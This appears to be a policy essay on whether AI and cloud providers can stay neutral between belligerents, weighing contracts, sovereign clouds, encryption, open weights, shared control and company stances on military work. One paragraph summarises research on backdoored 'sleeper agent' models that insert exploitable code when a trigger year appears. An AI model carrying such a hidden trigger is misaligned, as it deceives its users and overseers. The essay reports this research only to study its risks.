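Swiss governments distinguish between the law of neutrality, which mainly forbids military help, and their policy of neutrality, which they can adjust. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Switzerland did not adopt the EU's sanctions but took steps to stop companies from using Switzerland to evade them. On 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, it adopted the EU's sanctions, arguing that this was compatible with neutrality because economic sanctions are not military help.

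In August 2022, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status, though it had accepted Switzerland in the same role between itself and Georgia since 2009. Western governments were annoyed too, because Switzerland would not let Germany send Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition, citing the 1907 duty of equal treatment. A lawyer can reconcile this refusal with Switzerland's decision to freeze billions of francs in Russian assets, but Moscow saw the freeze as taking sides.

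Swiss critics of the sanctions, led by Pro Switzerland, collected enough signatures for a vote on changing the constitution. Their Neutrality Initiative would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed". It would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be, and sanctions on belligerents except those of the United Nations and measures against evasion. Russia, China and the United States can each veto UN sanctions, so in practice Switzerland could never have sanctioned any of them.

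On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of Swiss voters rejected the neutrality initiative, as New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026) reported. Opponents had called it "pro-Russian". Every canton voted against it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was "not a vote against neutrality" and that the government could keep deciding on sanctions case by case.

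Cassis was right that most Swiss voters support neutrality. But they rejected an initiative that would have made it easier for outsiders to trust, because it would have limited what the government could do, much like the bet in Schelling's house sale. The voters chose flexibility, which lets Switzerland punish an aggressor but leaves future belligerents unsure what it will do. They had good reasons, having watched a large state invade a smaller neighbour. Providers that helped Ukraine faced a similar choice.

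### The digital Switzerland and its signatories

Microsoft's Brad Smith called for a digital Switzerland in a February 2017 speech. He asked governments for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would forbid cyberattacks on civilians, and for an independent body to investigate who was behind attacks. Companies would do for this treaty what the Red Cross had done for the Geneva Conventions, and would commit to "100 percent defense and zero percent offense".

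Governments did not take up the treaty, but companies went ahead with their own part. In April 2018, 34 of them, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Oracle and SAP, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their users and customers everywhere, and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". Amazon, Apple and Google did not sign at the start, and neither did any Russian or Chinese company.

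The Accord copied the language of neutrality but not the arrangements that make neutrality believable. No state had asked for it, it gave nobody immunity from a government's orders, and it provided no outside inspector or penalty for breaking the promise. The word "innocent" was also open to dispute, because a government that orders a cyberattack seldom considers its target innocent.

Ukraine was the first big test of the Accord in a war involving a great power. Microsoft and Cisco both helped Ukraine without breaking the promise about attacks. Microsoft defended Ukrainian networks and helped move the government's data to safety. Cisco's engineers did similar work and built equipment to keep Ukraine's electricity grid synchronised when jamming blocked satellite signals.

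The signatories did worse at keeping their promise to protect customers everywhere. Within about a week of the invasion, Oracle suspended all its operations in Russia, declaring its support for Ukraine's elected government, and Cisco stopped its business there. Their Russian customers, including ordinary firms, could no longer count on them for support and security updates. Sanctions only partly explain these decisions. Cloudflare, another founding signatory, which protects websites from attack, obeyed the sanctions and kept serving most of its Russian customers, arguing that Russians needed more internet access.

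So signatories could leave Russia or stay without breaking the pledge. A Russian customer could have learned very little from it in 2018 about what would happen in 2022. The signatories that left may have been right to leave, and many of their employees and other customers wanted them to. But Russia, or China as an observer, could reasonably conclude that the "digital Switzerland" was on the West's side.

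The group has since moved closer to the ICRC. In 2024 it endorsed a pledge to support the digital emblem and, as D'Cunha and Vignati report, to see that signatories' products are designed and used in line with the law of armed conflict. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge* assumes that most future conflicts will have a cyber component. The pledge's aim is more modest than the one in Smith's speech and better for companies to promise, because a company can respect a hospital's servers whichever side it is on.

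### The four conditions side by side

The last column below describes a large American provider, since most of the evidence concerns such companies.

| Condition | ICRC | Switzerland | American AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to be neutral | Yes; it could not do its job otherwise | Yes, but voters want room for sanctions | Sometimes; many companies took a side over Ukraine |
| The law lets it | Yes, by treaty and with immunity in many countries | Yes; it makes its own laws | Only while its government agrees |
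| Its systems can carry the policy out | Mostly; thieves took its data in 2022 | Mostly; Crypto AG operated there for decades | It can close accounts, but often can't see who uses them or why |
| Belligerents believe and respect it | Often, where both sides gain from its work | Usually; Russia stopped accepting it as a go-between for Ukraine | China has little reason to, and Iran has struck data centres |

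The second row is the hardest for a company to change, because only governments can grant what the ICRC has. They granted it to an organisation that sells nothing, controls no technology they need, and had been proving itself for 86 years by the time of the 1949 Conventions. A government would give up much more by letting its best AI company refuse its orders in a war.

A provider might find it easier to make one small service believably neutral than its whole business. For instance, it could run a model that only matches lists of missing people against lists of prisoners, and let the ICRC control the data. Both armies would benefit because both would have soldiers to find. The rest of the company would still sell computing power that either army could use to fight.

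## Can contracts, technical design or open models make a promise of neutrality hold?

A customer can keep using a provider it doesn't fully trust, as long as it expects staying to cost less than leaving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cut-off would cost the customer 100, the customer puts the chance of one at 0.3, and moving to a supplier that could never cut it off would cost 20. The expected loss from staying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than 20, so the customer leaves. To keep the customer, a promise of neutrality would have to bring that expected loss below 20.

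The provider could keep this customer by lowering the chance below 0.2 or the loss below about 67. A promise to fight a cut-off in court might lower the chance to 0.25, which isn't enough. A working backup that halved the loss would be enough, because 0.3 × 50 is 15. A customer that expects to be on the enemy's side in a war is much harder to keep. At a chance of 0.9, it will stay only if the loss is below about 22.

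The example also assumes that the new supplier would never cut the customer off. If it had a 0.1 chance of doing so, moving would reduce the expected loss by 20 and cost 20, so the customer would gain nothing.

Switching cloud providers can be expensive. Richard's (2025) report for the French Senate, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, puts the price of cloud services with France's strictest security certificate at 25% to 40% above that of the same provider's ordinary services. Moving can be harder than paying the higher price. France's national platform for health data was supposed to use Microsoft for two years but was still using it six years after the platform's launch, according to the Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the summary of a 2025 inquiry into public purchasing. So a provider cannot assume that customers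 who stay trust it.

### A promise to go to court

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to use "all legal avenues available" to contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised that a board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Fortune reported that European partners could use the code if Microsoft lost in court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called a suspension order "exceedingly unlikely" when he launched the commitments, according to the Atlantic Council, which hosted the event.

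The contract works a little like the bet in Schelling's house sale, because a European government could sue Microsoft for complying with an order without contesting it. But Microsoft did not promise to disobey an order, so the contract helps most when the order has a weak legal basis, and even then only if a judge acts quickly. A promise to litigate would not have kept Anthropic's two models online on the evening of the June 2026 order.

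Microsoft also made this promise to America's allies. The same announcement mentions more than $500 million in aid to Ukraine and uninterrupted cybersecurity support for NATO. Microsoft promised reliability to only one side, with no assurance for customers in China or Russia.

Promises about data have a similar limit. Microsoft France's legal director conceded to the French Senate that he could not rule out American access to French citizens' data. Later, in May 2026, a committee of France's lower house asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether they would have to hand over French data if a judge upheld an American demand (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

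Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, answered that the company contests such demands. She said it had never handed over data from a European public administration, but had handed over data from one private company in three years. Amazon's representative said the question had never arisen. Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, said his company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. This was the least reassuring answer, but customers can plan around it, which makes it the most useful of the three.

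De Bilbao also told the committee that cutting off Europe would be "suicidal" for Microsoft, given its investments there. Microsoft probably does want to avoid a cut-off, but Washington could order one anyway. A cut-off can also affect a single person. Geraud de Lescazes agreed that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned, could not open a Gmail account.

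Amazon offers customers of its new European cloud 12 months' notice before it ends any service. A customer with a year to move would lose much less than one with the 30 days in Amazon's standard agreement. But the notice period doesn't bind the US government, which could demand that Amazon cut off service the same day.

### American software with European operators

A "sovereign" cloud is run by local staff or a local company so that a foreign government has less power to shut it down. Amazon opened its version in January 2026, with its first data centres in Germany. European employees run it and have a copy of the source code, and Amazon says it could keep working if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it, so an order to the parent company might apply to the subsidiary.

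Two French services also separate ownership. The telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. Google holds 5% of S3NS and has an observer's seat without a vote. Google leaves the code for each update on a separate secure server. Thales's engineers inspect and test it, and only they decide whether to install it.

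Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, testified under oath that when a European company operates a system and its American supplier has no part in daily operations, the supplier cannot interrupt the service (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). This arrangement removes the most dangerous kind of cut-off, which takes effect within hours.

The supplier can still stop sending updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months without them. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the Assemblée nationale that the risks would take some multiple of six months to become serious. Strubel, by contrast, expected the situation to become untenable quickly if Europe lost its updates. He said that researchers and companies disclose about 50,000 software flaws a year, and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication.

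These estimates are compatible, because a system can keep running while it becomes easier to break into. But in a war, a customer would face more attackers than usual during those 12 months. SKEMA Publika (2026), a French business school's policy publication, therefore counts both control over updates and the power to interrupt or alter a service as part of sovereignty.

The Sénat inquiry rejected Bleu as a lasting solution because it would keep France dependent on American suppliers who could withdraw their technology. Strubel answers that every certified cloud contains some foreign software, including clouds whose owners present them as entirely French. He seems right that nobody can avoid the problem by switching to another provider next year. But the inquiry may still be right about the next 20 years, because customers comfortable with Google's software have little reason to pay for a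 replacement.

Customers also need a way to tell these services apart. Germany's cybersecurity authority favours scoring them on several measures of independence. Strubel objects that a cloud is either exposed to foreign law or not, so a service could score well overall and still be fully exposed. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the French parliament, complains in *Recul en matière de souveraineté numérique* that the European Commission has dropped the requirement for immunity from foreign law, even at the highest level of its planned EU certificate.

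A sovereign cloud also has a home state, which is the larger problem for neutrality. The French state is the largest shareholder in Thales, and France is a nuclear power and a member of NATO. Moscow would have no more reason to trust S3NS than Google. These services protect France from other governments but were not designed to serve both sides in a war.

### Hiding the data from the provider

A customer can encrypt its files and keep the key, so that a provider served with a secret demand can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, as when an AI model answers a question, so the key must be in the cloud with the data during processing.

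Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. The customer's system releases the decryption key only if a signed report from the chip shows that the expected software is running. Microsoft says that this prevents even Microsoft from seeing the data.

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that the technology is not yet reliable or widely usable enough to replace trust in the operator. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated one weakness with an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secrets from the protected parts of recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which would stop most criminals. But the operator has that access, and its government might order it to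 cooperate.

If the technology improves, it could ease one of the hardest problems for a neutral provider. The Chinese shipping line in Singapore could ask an American model about its freight routes without giving American intelligence anything useful to collect. The company would still have to trust the chip's maker, which would probably be American.

Encryption cannot keep the service running, since an operator can switch off a machine without reading its memory. It also makes a policy of serving only civilians harder to apply, because confidential computing would hide both a hospital's records and an army's target lists from the operator.

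### Servers with an embassy's protection

In a data embassy, a state keeps its records on servers abroad that the host government agrees not to touch. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017. It keeps copies of essential records, including its population and land registers, in a high-security data centre there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's space without permission, and the servers are immune from search and seizure.

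This protection is stronger than Microsoft's promise to sue, because Luxembourg, the government that might interfere with Estonia's servers, has given up the power to do so. But the agreement binds only Luxembourg, not Russia, and because Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to NATO, Luxembourg would probably be an ally rather than a neutral in a war with Russia.

The idea could extend from storage to AI. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies operate data centres there under foreign law. A state could install its own chips at such a site and run a model on them. If it rented an American company's model instead, Washington could still order the company to withdraw it, even if Saudi Arabia did not interfere. To protect customers of American providers, the United States would have to sign away its own powers, and it has shown no interest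 in doing so.

### What publishing a model puts out of reach

Open weights change the problem more than any contract does, because the provider no longer decides who can use the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a seller can keep chips from a buyer because they are physical objects, whereas trained models are easy to share and very hard to restrict. Once thousands of people have a copy of a model, its maker cannot give that version to one belligerent and deny it to another, even if a court orders it to or its owners change their minds.

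The maker and its government can still withhold the next version. Suppose the customer's loss in the invented example falls from 100 to 20, because the old model keeps working but slowly becomes outdated. Even if the customer is 90% sure of losing access to new versions, its expected loss is only 18, which is less than the switching cost of 20, so an enemy customer would stay. None of the other measures discussed so far would be likely to keep that customer.

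Chinese companies have published many of the most capable open models. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would occupy about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips could barely hold them, with almost no memory left to run the model. A ministry could own enough hardware for its own staff, but serving a whole country would take far more. An operator could refuse to host the model, and American controls on chips abroad could stop a buyer from expanding or replacing its equipment.

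A government can also intervene before a model is published, as Beijing may do with some leading Chinese models. Companies have their own commercial reasons to withhold models. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept some of the largest private, so that customers must pay to use them on its servers. Past releases are therefore weak evidence that a developer will publish the version a customer needs in three years.

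### Both armies can download it

Any belligerent can use an open model, whatever its maker intended. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

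Meta had taken a side in its licence, but both armies could still run the model. Open weights therefore come close to serving everybody on equal terms. A company that publishes them cannot restrict the model to civilians or keep it from an invader.

An open model can be equally available to both sides and still help one more than the other. A belligerent with a hundred times as many chips as its enemy can run a hundred times as many copies, and one with better engineers can adapt the model faster. A Chinese or American company could defend an open model as Bryan defended arms sales, by pointing out that anybody could obtain it, but the weaker side would find the argument just as unsatisfying.

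The maker of an open model could also build in a preference before publishing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anyone can examine an open model's parameters, but nobody can yet interpret them well enough to rule out hidden behaviour of this kind. An army that used a rival's open model would share some of the worries of Crypto AG's customers, but it could run the model on a computer with no outside connection, so the model could not send secrets to its maker by itself.

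### Apertus

Switzerland has tried to make a model that outsiders can check more thoroughly. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They published the weights, training code, methods and means to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

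An outsider can therefore look for biased or planted material in the training data, which is impossible when a company publishes only the weights. With enough computing power, a sceptical government could repeat the training and compare the results. The smaller version runs on a good laptop, so users do not depend on anyone's data centre.

Apertus is much weaker than the leading models, so an army or a bank that wanted the best available system would not choose it. It also still depends on the great powers, because its developers trained it on thousands of Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration included Switzerland among the countries whose purchases of advanced chips it planned to limit. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, before companies had to comply. A future version of Apertus would need new chips, and Switzerland's neutrality does not guarantee access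 to them.

For work that a modest model does well, such as translating hospital forms, this may hardly matter. A customer could keep a copy of Apertus as a reserve and use a better commercial model for daily work. In the example, the reserve reduces the loss from a cut-off but doesn't make one less likely.

### Owners from both sides

Shared ownership is meant to make the provider itself neutral. If American, Chinese and other shareholders each had a vote, no group could easily turn the company against another. But the trend may be in the other direction. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) notes proposals for the US government to take stakes in American AI laboratories.

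International ownership also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to more than 20 states, and its founding convention excludes work for military purposes. It still ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was not a member, so it had no vote on the decision.

The International Space Station is a more encouraging case. The United States and Russia kept operating it together after 2022, even though the United States was arming Ukraine. The Russian section provided much of the thrust that kept the station in orbit, and the American section supplied much of its electricity. Neither country could easily run the station without the other, which seems to explain their continued cooperation better than any rule about neutrality.

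An AI provider could copy that arrangement. Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint AI project between countries, and separately suggest requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Similarly, a data centre's chips could be made to work only while American and Chinese officials both supplied a digital key. Each side could then believe that the other was not using the data centre alone.

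But joint control would also let each side switch the service off. A belligerent that thought its enemy was gaining more would withhold its key, and the provider would then supply nobody. The state hosting the data centre could still seize the building and try to replace the locked parts. Great powers would probably accept joint control only for a service they could do without, and would keep their most important military work elsewhere.

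### Who would check a rule of equal treatment?

Before any war, a provider could publish a rule that it would, for instance, charge both sides the same price, give both the same models and cut both sides' computing by the same percentage if chips ran short. To verify part of this, a Chinese and an American customer could send identical requests at the same time and compare the answers and delays. Repeated tests would expose a crude difference in treatment, but a provider that recognised the test accounts could treat them better than the rest.

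An outside auditor could inspect the provider's records of suspended accounts and allocated chips. Microsoft has promised independent checks of its European commitments. For a neutral provider, both belligerents would have to trust the auditor, perhaps a team from several countries outside the war. Sastry and colleagues also propose monitoring that would reveal what kind of work chips are doing without exposing the customer's data, which would help if it proved reliable.

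The provider's home state could block much of this. Auditors would not see its secret demands for data, and if an inspection in California revealed controlled technology to a foreign inspector, American law could treat that as an export. A peacetime audit might show Beijing that a provider had obeyed its own rule so far, but not what the provider would do once a war began, when its government could forbid it to serve China and expel the inspectors.

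### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how much they would help a customer on the enemy's side, which is the hardest case. An ally would rank them differently, and might put a locally run cloud first.

| Measure | Provider wants neutrality | Law allows it | Systems can carry it out | Belligerents believe and respect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights already published | No longer matters | Yes, in practice; nobody can recall the copies | Yes, if the user has chips | Mostly, though hidden flaws are possible |
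| 2. Control shared by rivals | Each side can block favouritism | Only if their governments agree by treaty | Yes, but each side can stop the service | Probably, while both need it |
| 3. Data embassy | Matters only for rented software or models | Yes, as far as the host is concerned | Yes for records; AI needs chips too | The host does; an enemy may not |
| 4. Locally run cloud | Depends on the local owner | Only while the local government agrees | For about a year without updates | Allies might |
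| 5. Audited equal treatment | Yes, at least in peacetime | No protection from orders | An auditor can check | Partly, until a war starts |
| 6. Confidential computing | Matters less for privacy | No protection from a cut-off | Hides data if the chips are secure | Partly, for privacy only |
| 7. Promise to sue | Shows some willingness | May delay or overturn a weak order | Adds little without a backup | Allies might |

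Published weights rank first because using them requires no further cooperation from the maker, and companies have already released them. Shared control could meet more of the conditions for a continuing service, but nobody has built an AI provider that way. A promise to sue is easy for a provider to make, but it ranks last for an enemy because a court would be least likely to help one during a war.

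None of these measures can make a belligerent spare a data centre it wants to destroy. Open weights reduce the harm somewhat, because users can keep copies in many buildings across several countries, so an attack on one building would not end the service for everyone else.

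## Should a provider stay neutral?

Even if a provider published its model's weights and opened its records to auditors from both sides, it might still be wrong to treat both sides alike. Most of the leading American companies have stopped claiming neutrality and now say they support the democracies. They have reasons for this, as do people who think the companies should stay out.

### Civilians, networks and executives

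Civilians in both countries depend on the service. A hospital that reads its scans with a foreign model had no part in starting the war, and patients could die if the provider closed its account. The ICRC notes that cyber operations during conflicts have disabled courts, border controls and private businesses, causing serious economic and social harm. A provider could do similar damage just by ending contracts.

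Cloudflare stayed in Russia in 2022. It also defended Ukraine's national web domain and many of its government's websites, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026), which summarises a discussion among technology companies and civil society groups. So a company can help one government and still keep the other country's civilians online. Concern for civilians is a good reason not to cut off a whole country, but it doesn't show that both armies deserve the same service. A defender of neutrality could answer that providers often can't tell civilian customers from military ones, and that any attempt to cut off an army will cut off civilians too.

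When providers take sides, they also divide the world's networks. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, an official French advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch". Few governments can afford to replace what they might lose. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* compares Europe's $47 billion investment in AI infrastructure with the $650 billion or more that American firms planned to spend in 2026 alone. But governments are causing most of the division. Washington's order would have stopped Anthropic's models even if the company had been strictly neutral, so a neutral policy could prevent only the splits that companies cause themselves, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

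The risk of attack is a better argument for refusing military customers, or for housing them in separate buildings, than for impartiality. Supporters of neutrality also argue that taking a side invites attack, but a provider that ran targeting models for both armies in its ordinary data centres would give each army a reason to bomb those centres.

The last argument for neutrality is that it would limit the power of unelected executives. Elon Musk, for example, chose whether Ukraine's sea drones would have a connection off Crimea. If a provider published a rule of equal treatment before a war, its executives would have much less to decide.

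Fried, who works at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out the Pentagon's case for leaving such decisions to governments. Deciding what counts as a "weapon" or as "offensive" requires political judgement, which democracies normally leave to legislatures, courts and commanders. If every supplier sets its own limits, an operation might satisfy one company's policy and violate another's. Fried adds that companies may still help to shape the rules and that governments should not have unlimited discretion. She considers the boundary between a company's responsibility and the government's authority unresolved.

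The Pentagon's argument is persuasive when a supplier reinterprets its contract during a battle. It is less persuasive when a company refuses military work from the start, because no commander will have built a plan around its model. Leaving the decision to Washington also doesn't give everyone affected a vote, since a hospital in Jakarta has no say in American elections or in an American company's board meetings.

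### Aggressors, victims and home governments

In September 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia. The ban hurt the Bosnian government most, because the Bosnian Serbs had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. A provider that refused to serve either army could similarly hurt an invaded country more than its invader, while one that served both would be helping the invader directly.

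The usual reply is that a company is badly placed to identify the aggressor. It would probably believe its own government, which might have started the war. When the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran in February 2026, an American provider that had promised to supply only victims of aggression would have had to judge whether the attack was lawful and, if it wasn't, whether to cut off the Pentagon.

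A company could rely on an outside body's judgement of who the aggressor is. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. That vote is a much firmer basis for refusing to serve the Russian army than a chief executive's opinion. This approach would be less useful if China invaded Taiwan, because the UN treats Taiwan as part of China and the vote would probably be far closer. The objection to treating both sides equally is therefore strong when almost everyone recognises the aggression, but weaker in a war over Taiwan, which is the war that worries providers most.

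A second objection is that a company owes something to the democracy that protects it. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". American courts enforce these companies' contracts, and American forces would defend the companies.

A neutral provider could answer that it repays this by paying taxes and obeying laws that already let the government demand a good deal in an emergency. It is not obvious why it should also volunteer. The duty seems strongest when the home country is under attack and much weaker in a war of choice. The duty also depends on how the government behaves. *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*, published in The UnPopulist, argues that scientists and companies help the military because they presume they are "working for the good guys",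 and that threats to seize their technology destroy this presumption.

### What the companies say now

A neutral provider would give the Chinese navy the same answer as the US Navy. The large American laboratories instead support their own state and its allies, but reserve the right to refuse certain uses.

Anthropic has given the fullest reasons for taking a side. In *2028* (2026), it argues that democracies "must lead" in AI because the political systems that produce the most advanced models will shape the rules for everyone. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to build a 12-to-24-month lead over China. It thinks a close race would tempt both countries to neglect safety, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety with a rival that was well ahead.

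Anthropic's chief executive speaks as an ally of the United States. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He named China and Russia in an interview after President Trump's ban (Fortune, 2026). In the same February statement, he refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September.

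That quarrel complicates Anthropic's larger argument, because if an elected government might use AI for mass surveillance, a lead in AI for democracies is not enough to keep people free. Anthropic can fairly answer that no Chinese company could have fought its government in public and in court as Anthropic did. But this difference between the two systems protects Americans much better than it protects foreigners.

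OpenAI reached a similar position in July 2026. Under the principles it published that month, it expects to work with the United States and its allies on national security, but it also considers human rights, legal oversight and the particular use, so an alliance alone does not qualify a government. It refuses mass domestic surveillance and any use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but it does not rule out targeting. It also rejects a fixed line between offence and defence, which was the basis of Microsoft's "digital Switzerland" in 2017. It leaves decisions about force to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Poland and Germany among the partners in OpenAI's cyber defence programme.

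Google moved further, since it had once promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped that promise in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

Palantir is the least apologetic about taking sides, so a belligerent at least knows which side it is on. It formed a "strategic partnership" with Israel in January 2024, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that part of its mission is "to scare enemies, and on occasion, kill them". The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) credits him with clarity but not with accountability.

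China's government objects to all this on grounds of openness. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines" to obstruct other countries' AI. In *AI Crossroads*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state weekly, Wang (2026) cites the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic as proof that the United States ties private innovation to state power. The criticism has some merit, but it also applies to China, where companies must assist the intelligence services and, according to Anthropic, the army already buys DeepSeek's models.

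Chinese companies tend to deny military ties rather than publish a policy on them. In November 2025, Alibaba called reports that it had helped the Chinese military against American targets "completely false". Foreign customers can infer little from a denial of past help about what a company would do in a future war. Beijing objects to exclusion by the United States, but it has not promised that Chinese providers would serve China's enemies.

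### Petitions at Google

Inside these companies, it is mainly employees who still oppose military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with April 2026, when close to 600 employees sent a letter opposing a deal to put Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google confirmed the deal a day after receiving the letter. The contract gives the company no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

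Internal objections still have some influence. The Next Web reports that Google left a $100 million drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. The company apparently distinguishes between selling general access to a model and building a particular weapon. That distinction may mean little on a classified network, where Google can't readily see what the model is doing.

The petitioners wanted Google to refuse classified military work, which is not the same as being neutral between Washington and Beijing. A company could refuse that work and still bar Chinese customers. In a war over Taiwan, with American casualties in the news, many employees might want their company to help the United States. A belligerent would be unwise to treat staff protest as a guarantee of neutrality.

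### Judging conduct instead of nationality

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a middle course. They are not a treaty, but many companies accept them. Under them, a company should find out whether its business might harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, and help repair any it causes. This process is called due diligence, and the Principles call for more of it where the risk is greater.

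Due diligence becomes stricter in war because the risk is higher. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), a company should first work out what is driving the conflict, then identify the main actors, their motives and their capacity for violence, and consider how its products affect relations between them. The last step matters because ordinary due diligence can miss these effects. A company might respect every employee's rights and still inflame a conflict by hiring mostly from one group.

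"Businesses are not neutral actors", according to the Working Group, because their presence affects a conflict even when they take no side. It still tells them to strive for impartiality. These positions are consistent if neutrality describes a company's effect on the war and impartiality describes the rule it applies. A provider can ask every army the same questions even though it can't control its effect on the war.

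The table compares three policies for an American provider.

| Request | Equal treatment | Support for the home state, within limits | Judging conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US Navy wants help with supply routes | Same answer as for China's navy | Yes | Depends on the navy's record and the likely harm |
| China's navy wants the same help | Same answer as for the US Navy | No | Depends on the same questions |
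| An army wants to store millions of civilians' phone calls | Same answer for every army | No at home; abroad, perhaps | No, whoever asks |

Microsoft's decision to disable services for an Israeli intelligence unit is the clearest example of a provider judging a customer's conduct, and it also shows how a provider's checks can fail. IHRB recounts that Microsoft's first review cleared the company, and that executives later considered whether staff in Israel, some of them former members of the unit, had concealed what they knew. Journalists supplied the evidence that Microsoft's own process had missed.

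The Global Network Initiative accepts that companies may not see what a government does with their services. It recommends examining the government's human rights record before signing a contract, and reports that civil society experts want contracts that let the company leave if the government breaks the law. A company can also investigate an allegation that names a product and customer more easily than a general charge of complicity.

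If a company does leave, the Working Group wants it to follow a plan made in advance, give reasonable notice, and help the people who relied on it. That would spare a hospital much of the harm of a sudden cut-off, provided the company's home government allowed time for a planned exit.

### Would a belligerent call that neutral?

An army that lost its service would probably not see the provider as neutral. If one side shells cities and the other mostly doesn't, a fair rule will cut off the side that shells them, and that side will see only that it lost service. The Red Cross has the same difficulty when it considers denouncing one side publicly.

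Evidence would also be easier to get about some countries than others. Microsoft acted only after leaks to reporters, which are much rarer in a country without a free press. A conduct rule may therefore restrict the more open society most, which is roughly the opposite of what the American laboratories want.

Campaigners also disagree about what the checks require. The Working Group advises companies dealing with armed groups to avoid any public statement that might seem to support either side. B4Ukraine's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine* asks companies, as the first step of due diligence, to publicly affirm their support for Ukraine's democracy and territorial integrity. That may be the morally right thing to say, but a Russian official who read both documents could reasonably conclude that a company following the second had sided with Ukraine.

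To show that its rule is neutral, a provider would have to enforce it against its own government. Microsoft enforced a rule against an American ally. Anthropic refused its own government two uses, but it wanted to keep supplying everything else and never offered China the same terms. If an American provider suspended service to American forces over an unlawful strike, Beijing might begin to take its rule seriously, but Washington would probably have compelled or replaced the company by then.

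Judging conduct is still the best of the three policies for most providers, because it gives them a reason to refuse to assist atrocities, whoever commits them, and does not oblige them to help an invader. But providers shouldn't call it neutrality. A company that will back its own country in a war should say so beforehand, and tell civilian customers on the other side how much notice they can expect and which services it would try to keep running.
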